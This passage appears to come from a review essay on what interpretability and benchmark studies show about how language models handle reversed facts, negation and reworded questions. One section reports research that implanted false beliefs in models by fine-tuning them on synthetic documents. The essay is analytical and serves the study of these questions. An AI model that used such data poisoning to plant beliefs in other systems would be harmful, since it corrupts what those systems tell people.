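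Success depended on *weight decay*, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so favours simpler solutions. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, three at each of nine settings. All the models with weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some still failed while others got nearly all of them right. The names in this experiment had several tokens, so an ordinary transformer can sometimes learn to reverse facts about such names, although Wang and Sun's results might suggest otherwise.

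The test was easier than naming Daphne Barrington from a description of her film. Members of a family shared a middle and a last name, and only three people in each family could be the answer for any given relation. A model that used only the family and the relation, and not the person, would be right a third of the time. The best models were right more than 98 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues then looked for a structure that could explain the difference between the models that passed and those that failed. They gave each possible fact a score

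score(s, r, o) = sᵀ M_r o

where s and o are the model's internal states for two people, and M_r is a table of weights for the relation r. The formula is called *bilinear*, and it treats inverses in a convenient way. Swapping the rows and columns of the table for *husband* gives a table that should work for *wife*, because sᵀ M o always equals oᵀ Mᵀ s. In a model that had passed the test, scores of this kind picked out the right person more than 95 per cent of the time in the middle layers, and the swapped tables also worked well. In a model that had failed, accuracy was low in every layer, often near the one in three expected from guessing.

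A probe of this sort shows only that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Kim and colleagues therefore also edited the models, retraining part of a single layer until the model named a different man as a woman's husband. The edit almost always worked. In the models that had passed the reversal test, related answers usually changed to match, so that the model named the woman as the new husband's wife and him as her children's father. These answers hardly ever changed in the models that had failed. The edit also disturbed unrelated facts less in the models that had passed. Checking unrelated facts is important because an edit that made the new man's name a likely answer to every question would have changed the related answers too.

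Kim and colleagues found that their edits spread best when they changed layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. They suggest that an edit has to reach the representation while it is still forming. If so, researchers should look for a shared representation well before the point where the model gives its answer.

Kim and colleagues studied small models trained only on tidy statements about families, and they do not claim that large language models work the same way. The results of editing pretrained models are much less encouraging. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an edit makes a model say that Paris is the capital of England instead of France, and the reverse test is whether the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. When Xu, Ma and colleagues edited a Llama 3 model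 with 8 billion parameters using a method called AlphaEdit, it recalled 98.45 per cent of the edited facts in the forward direction and 0.88 per cent in reverse. When they put the changed facts in the prompt instead, it gave 51.78 per cent of the reverse answers correctly.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may only have added a new forward link. The new reverse answer, Paris, also has to compete with London, which the model has often seen as England's capital. Competition would not fully explain the failures, because an edit that partly worked should still make Paris more likely. Xu and colleagues found that most editing methods did not raise the probability of the new reverse answer. So those edits did not affect anything that the reverse question depends on, but some other intervention might.

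For facts in the prompt, there is some evidence that models represent an entity the same way across roles. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activity is the sum of one part for who the entity is and another for its role. The researchers recorded a model's activity for the same name in two roles and subtracted one recording from the other to estimate the effect of changing the role. If identity and role combine by addition, the same difference should work for any name. When the researchers applied it to the model's activity for other names, the model's responses were consistent with this prediction.

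A similar experiment on facts from training would directly test whether a large model has a unified representation of them. Researchers would look for a state that identifies Mary Lee Pfeiffer both when the model reads her name and when it is about to produce it. They would then change that state and see whether the answers to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" change together, while answers about other actors and their mothers stay the same.

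## Do models understand "not"?

A model that answers "Madrid" both to "What is the capital of Spain?" and to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may be processing the two questions the same way, so that "not" has no effect. Or "not" may make "Madrid" less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. Early research on negation suggested the first explanation. Researchers who have looked inside more recent models mostly find evidence for the second.

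Early studies tested BERT, a blank-filling model that Google released in 2018, and similar models. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Allyson Ettinger tested BERT with material from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. BERT did well on the categories that nouns belong to and showed some sensitivity to who did what to whom, but it showed "clear failures with the meaning of negation". Ettinger cautioned that her test sets were small. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze tested models with negated statements in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They concluded that pretraining does not teach models enough about negation, according to *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that later studies found some blank-filling models do respond to negation when the prompt gives enough context.

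At first, larger left-to-right models still had trouble with negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, summarise two studies from 2023. Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks and found that larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been fine-tuned on instructions. Iker García-Ferrero and colleagues built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues, and that fine-tuning helped but did not fully solve the problem.

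### Repeating a right answer

Yoon and colleagues tested eight newer models on 52,743 of their 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions, and kept the rest for studying and training the models. They took the questions from six existing benchmarks. Two cover facts about the real world, two cover invented worlds described in an accompanying text, and two ask about pictures, for example the colour of a shirt. They negated the questions by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

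They counted whether the model's answer changed after negation only if it had answered the original question correctly, and they judged the type of the new answer only if the answer had changed. The table gives the averages over the benchmarks, with the rate of change converted to the rate at which a model *repeated* its correct answer.

| Model | Original question right | Right answer repeated after negation | Changed answers of the right type |
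|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

The Gemma models improved with size, but the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the largest Gemma. The comparison isn't exact, because each model's repetition rate covers only the questions it had answered correctly, so models with more correct answers have harder questions in their samples. The Llama and OLMo results also exclude the picture questions.

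A failure of memory cannot explain these results, because a negated question counts only if the model had just answered the original correctly. Supplying the facts did not help much. On one of the two benchmarks about invented worlds, every model repeated its original answer to the negated question more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 65 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers were the same, including when the answers were its own. Yoon and colleagues compared its judgements on a sample of one Gemma model's answers with those of three human annotators. It agreed with the human majority on repetition 98 per cent of the time, so the judging is unlikely to have affected the results much.

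A bigger gap is that Yoon and colleagues do not say whether the models that can think before answering did so. A model that first wrote "The capital of Spain is Madrid, so I need a different city" would be unlikely to then answer "Madrid". If the commercial models answered without thinking, the table shows how they handle "not" when they answer immediately, and their error rates with thinking could be much lower.

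Yoon and colleagues found that, averaged over the six open models, the more confident a model was of its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer after negation. The strength of the pattern varied from model to model. One might instead expect a model that is sure the answer is Madrid to rule out Madrid easily.

They also found that a model tends to have a favourite answer to negated questions of a given kind. A model whose favourite is Paris answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" correctly but "What is not the capital of France?" incorrectly. Models changed their answer less often when the favourite was also the original answer, in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that could be compared. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2 per cent of the time when the two differed and 34.2 per cent when they were the same. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because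 an answer that a model often repeats under negation is more likely to be counted as its favourite.

### Is the question too odd?

Questions like these are odd enough that a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and ignore it. The benchmark's checks do not rule this out, because GPT-5.6 Luna was told to judge whether a question was grammatical, not whether it was natural or plausible. Yoon and colleagues did not report how people answer these questions.

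A clearer instruction would help settle the matter. If a model repeats "Madrid" when the question contains "not" but names another city when told to give an incorrect answer, it has probably misread an odd request. Yoon and colleagues made a version of their questions called "incorrect option", which used an instruction instead of a negating word, but they removed it from the benchmark.

The link with confidence fits either explanation, since a listener who knows the answer to the sensible question may also be quicker to assume that it was the one intended. The favourite answers are harder to explain as a charitable reading of the question. Models repeated themselves more often when the answer they had to avoid was their favourite alternative, but whether "not" looks like a slip should not depend on whether the question is about Spain or France.

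Less peculiar wording doesn't remove the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", the second of which could easily appear in a school exercise. The models still preferred an amphibian about half the time. These were *base models*, which are pretrained but not trained further as assistants, so their answers are also less likely to come from inferring what a questioner means. Odd wording probably explains some of the repeated answers that Yoon and colleagues found, but it isn't a good explanation for all of them.

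### How a model gets from Madrid to Paris

Yoon and colleagues next studied what happens inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, when they handle negation correctly. In each layer of a transformer, *attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a feed-forward layer, whose units are called *neurons*, processes the result. The model's answer depends on the representation of the last token of the prompt, so "not" can change the answer only if its effect reaches that token.

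Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" affects the answer by running the model on both versions of a question and swapping part of the activity from one run into the other. If a swap changes which answer the model rates as more likely, that part of the activity influences the answer. They found that "not" has little direct effect on the last token. It first affects the words that set the type of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and these words affect the last token in layers 22 to 25.

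Negation shifts the model's state at the last token in a similar direction whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the state after each original question from the state after its negated version, then averaged these differences over many pairs. In layer 22, the differences for individual pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the overall average, where 1 means the same direction. When they subtracted the average difference from the state after a negated question, Gemma returned to its original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. This worked much less well in Llama and Qwen.

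This signal does not specify a new answer. According to Yoon and colleagues, it sets off three changes that together produce one:

- Some attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain".
- Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Some neurons raise particular cities, such as Paris, above the rest.

The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates for every question of a given type, whichever answer the model has to avoid. Yoon and colleagues therefore describe the process as suppressing the original answer and promoting one of these candidates. They contrast it with accounts of human negation in which people use what is being denied to work out what to exclude. A model that attends less to "Spain" retrieves less information about Madrid, which makes "Madrid" less likely but also leaves less information for checking a new answer.

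The evidence that these parts matter is fairly good. When Yoon and colleagues reset five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the original question, the original answer returned in 56 per cent of the cases in which Gemma had avoided it. Resetting random heads and neurons had almost no effect. But the neurons "promote" the alternative partly in a relative sense. When the researchers instead doubled the change in the 256 neurons, the original answer became about 3,900 times less likely on geometric average and the alternative about three times less likely, so Paris overtook Madrid mainly because Madrid's probability fell further.

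When the model failed, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent in successful cases and from 38 to 17 per cent in failures. Artificially strengthening the changes made Gemma give a different answer in 42 per cent of 606 failures. "Not" therefore had an effect in many cases where the model's answer suggested it had none.

It is less clear why confident answers are harder to suppress. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the model retrieves the original answer more strongly in the cases where it fails, by measuring how much support the selected heads gave that answer in the question without negation. In all four models the support was slightly lower for the failures, though the difference was clear only in the smallest model. They accept that they have not shown stronger retrieval to be the cause.

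### Training the change to be larger

If the effect of "not" points the right way but is too small, making it larger should help. Yoon and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 3 12B towards an exaggerated version of its own behaviour. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a score. For each pair of questions, they computed target scores

target = original + β × (negated − original)

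where "original" and "negated" stand for the scores after each version of the question. With β = 1, the target is just what the model already does after negation. A larger β exaggerates the change.

Suppose the original question gives Madrid a score of 10 and Paris 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7. The model still answers "Madrid", although "not" has cut its lead from 4 points to 1. Yoon and colleagues choose the smallest β for which another answer leads Madrid by as much as Madrid led its nearest rival on the original question, so the correction is larger when the model was more confident at first. Here the required lead is 4 points, which takes a β of about 2.7 and gives target scores of about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris.

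They trained the model on only one of the six benchmarks. On the other five, it changed its answer 46.9 per cent of the time before training and 85.0 per cent afterwards, almost always to one of the right type. Its scores on general tests of ability hardly fell. The training targets came from the model's own response to "not", so the improvement is further evidence that this response was already there but too weak.

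The results of the other training methods show how the test can mislead. Penalising the original answer made the model change its answer nearly every time on the benchmark used for training, but only about half of the new answers were of the right type. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of acceptable alternatives, the model changed 96.8 per cent of its answers, and all the new ones were of the right type. But it had mostly learned one stock answer for each type of question, which it gave about 92 per cent of the time. When the stock answer was the one it had to avoid, it changed its answer only 18.8 per cent of the time, down from 34.2 per cent before training.

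A system could therefore score well by answering "Paris" to every question about what is not a capital, which requires no grasp of *not* beyond a cue to say "Paris". Yoon and colleagues report that their own method improved matters both when the favourite was the answer to avoid and when it wasn't. (The rates they give for the two groups, 40.2 and 67.1 per cent, are hard to square with an overall rate of 85 per cent, so they may have weighted the questions differently.)

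### A correct computation that loses

Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One pair might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair came with two possible answers, here "frog" and "dog". To be counted as correct, the model only had to give the right answer a higher score than the wrong one.

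Six base models with about 7 billion parameters each preferred the right answer 91.8 to 96.5 per cent of the time without negation. Adding negation lowered this to between 45.2 and 57.6 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Averaging over several possible answers for each prompt raised the negated scores only to between 52.8 and 64.2 per cent.

A coin-tosser would ignore the prompt, however, and these models did not. Zhou and colleagues defined *sensitivity* as the share of pairs for which adding "not" moves the scores in the right direction:

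score(dog | not) − score(frog | not) > score(dog | indeed) − score(frog | indeed)

If "frog" leads "dog" by 6 points after "indeed" and by 1 point after "not", the model still gives the wrong answer but counts as sensitive. Sensitivity was between 95.1 and 97.8 per cent in all six models.

This test is easy to pass. If "not" made a model less confident in every answer, the lead of "frog" would shrink and the model would count as sensitive, even if it had computed nothing about animals that aren't amphibians. Zhou and colleagues checked that the shift was larger than for pairs of words chosen at random, but that doesn't rule out a general loss of confidence. Their experiments on the models' internals are better evidence.

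They suspected that attention heads in the later layers were taking a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog", since the two words often occur together. To test this, they restricted the heads from a given layer onwards so that the last token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. This stopped the heads from bringing "amphibian" back in. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model. Llama-3.1 improved from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent when the restriction began at layer 17 of 32, and Mistral from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent. Accuracy on prompts without negation changed little.

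Removing part of a model probably wouldn't improve its answers to negated prompts unless the rest of the model already handled "not" to some extent. But Zhou and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best result, which they chose using the same prompts they measured it on, so the gain on new prompts would probably be smaller. Even in that best result, Llama got 32 per cent of the negated prompts wrong. The restriction removed about a third of its errors, which suggests that a shortcut contributes to the errors but not that it causes all of them.

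The shortcut may appear early in training. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of pretraining and found that accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply, then rose and levelled off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50 per cent, so the drop suggests that the model first learned to link "amphibian" with "frog" and only later learned to let "not" affect its answers.

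### Does a model represent "not an amphibian"?

The correct part of the computation could work in at least two ways. The model could call up animals in general and make amphibians less likely as answers, which Zhou and colleagues call *suppression*. Or it could form a representation of "not an amphibian" that leads directly to suitable answers, which they call *construction*. They found signs of both in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, with construction contributing more.

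In Llama, information about "not" reaches the position of the word it negates within the first few layers. Around layer 14, attention heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues translated these heads' output into the words it makes more likely, which included "solid" for "not gases", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model then sorted the words by whether they were related to the phrase. By its classification, the heads made at least one word related to the negated phrase more likely in more than 80 per cent of the examples. In more than 30 per cent, they made words related to the phrase without "not" less likely, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

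The 80 per cent figure comes from a lenient test, because one suitable word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough. The same count for prompts without "not" would show how many matches occur by chance. Encouragingly, though, the result agrees with the other experiments. The signs of construction were most frequent at layer 14, and disabling attention around that layer sharply reduced Llama's accuracy on negated prompts.

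Yoon and colleagues put much more weight on suppression, perhaps because they asked about a different kind of phrase. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar possibilities, solids and liquids, and an operating system that is not open source is very likely to be Windows. A model can learn from ordinary text what such phrases refer to. "Not the capital of Spain" has no usual meaning beyond "some other place", so there is little for a model to construct, and keeping the category while weakening "Madrid" may be the best it can do.

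The difference is also smaller than it seems from the labels. Raising the score of cities in general, and of Paris in particular, is a way of building a new answer, and Zhou and colleagues found suppression as well. The methods differ too, since Yoon and colleagues used models trained as assistants and let them answer freely. The difference in tasks seems a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require giving the same model both kinds of prompt.

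The two groups also explain failure differently. Zhou and colleagues blame a separate shortcut that overrides the correct result, whereas Yoon and colleagues say the correction itself can be too weak or favour the wrong answer. Both explanations could apply to the same mistake. If the final answer depends on the balance between signals for and against "frog", weakening the first or strengthening the second can change the answer. Each group changed one of these and saw some improvement.

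### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter more than its meaning. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on simple inferences with words like "probably" and "must". They might tell a model that Savir must be at the party, and then ask, "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is no. They also asked the question with "not correct", "invalid" and "not valid" in place of "incorrect". They turned thinking off wherever possible.

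Across all models, accuracy was 52.3 per cent with the prefix and 33.6 per cent with "not". Some of the most capable models had the largest gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent, and Gemma 4 12B's from 77.6 to 13.7 per cent. Four small models did slightly better with "not".

A score of 17.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions is far below chance. Sonnet answered yes to 23.5 per cent of the questions with a prefix and to 84.5 per cent of those with "not", which is roughly what it would do if it ignored "not". But people also answer this way. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that the party is tonight?" is usually inviting agreement, and the natural reply is "Yes, it is." Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their questions with "not" can be read this way, but their answer key counts that reply as an error. The gap between the two kinds of question may therefore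 show that the models have learned a common English idiom.

The idiom may not fully explain the results. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" can also invite agreement, yet average accuracy was 56.5 per cent on questions of that form, compared with 29.2 per cent on "Does it not follow that…?" A reader who took every such question as an invitation to agree should do badly on both. Perhaps one form invites agreement more strongly than the other. A comparison with human readers could test this.

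The study also shows that yes-or-no tests can easily mislead. Many models leaned heavily towards one answer whatever the question. The smallest Qwen3 model said yes almost every time, so it was nearly always right when the answer was yes and nearly always wrong when it was no. Hasan and colleagues therefore take the lower of a model's accuracy on yes-questions and its accuracy on no-questions. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The pattern was much the same on questions without negation, so a model that fails a yes-or-no question about a negated sentence may have no special trouble with "not".

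Models can do far better when the prompt explains what "not" means. Its meaning varies in everyday reasoning. A traveller who finds no 9.15 train on a timetable concludes that there isn't one, but a careful doctor who finds no allergy in a patient's notes does not conclude that the patient has none. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which of several readings to apply to a set of rules. Two of the most advanced models scored 100 per cent on the main set of problems, while the best open model scored between 59 and 74 per cent, depending on the reading. All the open models tested were sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half of the cases where order made no logical difference. So at least some models can apply an explicit definition of negation without error, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general cannot process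 "not".

### Training on text that denies a claim

Training on a denial may also teach a model the claim being denied. Someone who reads "It is not true that the mayor has resigned" in a newspaper should not come away believing that the mayor has resigned. But next-token training on that sentence trains the model to produce "resigned" after "the mayor has". Although the denial is part of the context in which the model learns this, nothing guarantees that the effect will be limited to that context when someone later asks about the mayor.

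*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments close to this case, in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts, then measured how far the models had come to accept the claims. In one variation, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and had been inserted into the training data to make models believe something false. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but training on them could still make the models more likely to accept the claims.

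The notices did weaken the implanted beliefs when the claims were egregiously false, but not when they were more plausible. The researchers also report that a model did not adopt a claim if, during training, it treated the claim as part of a role or a pretence.

These results show that a model can understand a denial when it reads one and still learn from the text as if the denial were much weaker. Each document denied the false claim in one sentence at the top, then asserted it at length, so the model was trained mostly to assert it. A notice at the top is also easier to lose track of than a "not" next to the verb, so the results do not show that a model trained on "The mayor has not resigned" would come to say that she has.

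### Does an overridden "not" count?

If Zhou and colleagues are right, Llama's middle layers often process "not an amphibian" correctly, but its late layers then favor "frog" anyway. One could say that Llama has the concept *not* but makes mistakes in using it, as a person who knows what "not" means may miss it when reading fast. One could also object that the late layers are as much a part of the model as the middle ones, so handling negation correctly in the middle layers doesn't show that the whole model has the concept.

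Llama prefers the right answer to about half of the negated prompts. It picks the amphibian 95 per cent of the time when the prompt calls for one, so if it ignored "not" entirely, we would expect it to be right on only about 5 per cent of the negated prompts. The correct internal operation therefore regularly decides the outcome, which weakens the objection. If having a concept is having an ability, as some accounts hold, then a model can have that ability, though poorly, even when other tendencies often override it.

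A condition like Peacocke's instead requires the thinker to see that a statement and its plain denial cannot both be true. None of the experiments on repeated answers tests this directly. If a model answered "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", someone could then ask it whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. Saying yes and withdrawing the first answer would suggest a lapse, while saying yes and defending both answers would make a much stronger case that the model lacks the concept of negation.

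It also matters how a model changes its answer when a prompt contains "not". If the model represents "not a gas" and uses that to reach "solid", its answer depends on what the prompt denies, as it should if the model has a concept of negation. An operation that weakens whatever answer comes first and substitutes a favourite only partly does what such a concept should. It gives the right answer about Spain because Paris happens not to be the capital of Spain. Fodor and Pylyshyn would object that such a system does not treat sentences of the same form alike, and the objection is strong here because "not" means the same thing whichever country the sentence is about. Gemma changed its answer less often when its favourite was the answer to avoid, and this is therefore better evidence of a defective grasp of *not* than how often it repeated answers overall.

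## Do reworded and logically equivalent questions get the same answer?

A model might answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then name another woman when the question is reworded. At least one of those answers is wrong, but the rewording may not be the cause. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can give contradictory answers even when the same question is repeated word for word.

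### How much disagreement comes from the wording?

Suppose a tester words a question in five ways, and the model gives one answer to four wordings and a different answer to the fifth. Six of the ten pairs of wordings then get the same answer, so paraphrase consistency is 60 per cent.

That looks poor. But imagine a model that pays no attention to wording and, however the tester asks, gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and one other answer 20 per cent of the time. The probability that two of its answers agree is

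0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

When this model is asked the same question twice in the same wording, its answers match only 68 per cent of the time. Five answers to the same wording would split four to one about 42 per cent of the time. In such a split, 60 per cent of the pairs of answers match, so a consistency of 60 per cent on one question is not evidence that the wording mattered. Only disagreement beyond the 32 per cent found with identical wording is due to rewording, and many reports leave out this baseline.

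The excess has a simple form. Let p(a) and q(a) be the probabilities that the model gives answer a to two wordings. Then

disagreement between the wordings − average disagreement within each wording = ½ Σ (p(a) − q(a))²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The right-hand side is zero if both wordings lead to the same probabilities, and positive otherwise.

Many testers avoid the problem by making the model always choose its most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. This removes most of the randomness but can magnify small effects. If there are two possible answers and a new wording lowers the probability of the first from 51 to 49 per cent, greedy decoding switches to the second.

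### The first systematic measurements

Systematic measurement began with ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both end with the name of the same television network. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and similar blank-filling models, and made the task easier by limiting the possible answers to those that fit the relation.

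The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave matching answers for 61.1 per cent of pairs. It was right 48.1 per cent of the time on one standard wording of each relation, and right on every wording for 29.5 per cent of the facts. These figures come from the model's top choice for each blank, so random sampling can't explain the disagreement.

Much of the instability seems to have had little to do with meaning. When two patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense, BERT-large still gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs. It is hard to identify a concept whose absence would make a model change its answer with the tense in some sentences but not in others.

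Elazar and colleagues also compared the model's internal states at the blank. States for the same wording with different subjects tended to cluster more than states for the same subject under different wordings. This is only weak evidence against a unified representation of each fact, because the clustering was just as visible for capitals, where BERT-large was 92 per cent consistent, and for nearly all the models its strength was unrelated to consistency. The part of the state that determines the answer may be too small to show up in such a comparison. The same problem affects attempts to compare the two directions of a fact.

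A perfect consistency score would not have been impressive either, because a program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would be 100 per cent consistent and 23.1 per cent accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that some real models similarly kept the same answer across almost all paraphrases of a question, but often with low accuracy. A model that refuses to answer any version of a question never contradicts itself, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the variation as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

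Changing only the layout of a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept every word of the prompt and varied only details such as capitals, spaces, and the punctuation after labels like "Passage". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. A missing concept can't explain these gaps, because the words that express the concepts stayed the same.

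### How scoring can exaggerate the problem

Some of this sensitivity was in the marking. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The scoring method had compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for these judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 values. It probably means 1.7.)

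Individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Human annotators checked the answers to a sample of questions, and for 73 per cent of the questions they gave all 12 answers the same verdict. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions hardly matter, but more than a quarter of the questions got both right and wrong answers. The instructions could still have little effect, because if each answer had an independent chance of only 2.6 per cent of departing from the usual verdict, all 12 would agree about 73 per cent of the time. Requiring all the wordings to agree is a much stricter test than comparing them in pairs, and each added wording makes it stricter.

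Their tests also changed only the instructions around a question. Rewording the question itself is closer to the paraphrase test.

### Tests on newer models

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on reworded questions from two benchmarks of facts and two of mathematics. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. People agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 question pairs. All models used greedy decoding.

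The table gives two measures for some of the models. The first is how often the original answer's label (such as right, wrong or not attempted) differs from the most common label across all wordings. The second is how often a question's wordings produce more than one label. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA: original differs from majority | TruthfulQA: conflicting labels | GSM8K: original differs from majority | GSM8K: conflicting labels |
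|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.4% | 28.3% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 13.7% | 25.8% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 23.1% | 39.2% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0% | 29.9% | 10.6% | 28.5% |

Average accuracy hides nearly all of this inconsistency. Qwen-3 1.7B got exactly the same score on TruthfulQA whether Faghih and colleagues marked its original answers or its majority answers, although the labels differed for 23 per cent of the questions.

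On SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, the same model produced conflicting labels for 47 per cent of the questions but got only about 1 per cent right. Most of these conflicts must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which is not a contradiction. This suggests that rewording changed the model's tendency to guess rather than what it treated as true.

Later in the year, the same group compared rewordings with repeats of the same question, which this study had not done. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues asked four models roughly 400 questions from three of these benchmarks. Each question came in seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times with random sampling. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often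 than repeated answers to the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1 per cent of the questions right, so its correctness had little room to vary.

For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, repeats of the same wording disagreed 6.6 per cent of the time, and different wordings disagreed 17.2 per cent of the time. More than a third of the disagreement between wordings therefore had nothing to do with wording, but the excess of 10.6 percentage points is substantial. When the only possible verdicts are right and wrong, the excess for each question equals the squared difference between the two wordings' probabilities of a right answer. An average excess of 10.6 points then corresponds to a typical difference of √0.106, or about 33 percentage points. This average could come from large effects on a few questions and none on the others.

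The main part of the study covered up to 21 models per benchmark. On TruthfulQA, the median model was right under some wordings and wrong under others for 55 per cent of the questions. Some of the rewordings were probably faulty, since human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2 per cent of the TruthfulQA pairs they saw. Each question had about eight rewordings, so if 2 per cent of them were bad and spread at random, about 15 per cent of the questions would include at least one. Faulty rewordings could therefore explain part of the 55 per cent, but not most of it.

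The four models in the repeated-sampling test were not among the strongest of 2026, and the evidence on somewhat better models is less direct. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose on six multiple-choice benchmarks when a question is altered but keeps its meaning. It tried three kinds of paraphrase and took the largest loss on each benchmark. These losses averaged 0.38 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning set to the minimum. Typing errors and odd spacing reduced accuracy more, by 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for GPT-5.

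The small loss for Claude is encouraging, but gains on some questions may have offset losses on others, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B. Romanou and colleagues estimate that such alterations account for more than a quarter of the variation in whether the two commercial models answer correctly. They asked each version of a question only once, so this estimate includes any random variation and is an upper limit, as they acknowledge.

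Thinking does not reliably make answers more consistent. When Faghih and colleagues switched on thinking in six Qwen-3 models, the average share of GSM8K problems the models solved under every wording rose from 70.5 to 78.3 per cent. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the same share fell from 51.6 to 40.6 per cent, although average accuracy dropped by only 3 points. It is unclear why. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 a little, reducing its average loss under three kinds of word-level damage from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

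When a prompt has no single right answer, most of the variation in responses comes from sampling. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 42 models respond 20 times each to 30 open-ended prompts and to four paraphrases of every prompt. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity was 0.821 among responses to the same prompt and 0.781 among responses to a prompt and its paraphrases. A tester who saw only the second number might blame the rewording for variation that comes mostly from sampling.

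### The same question in another language

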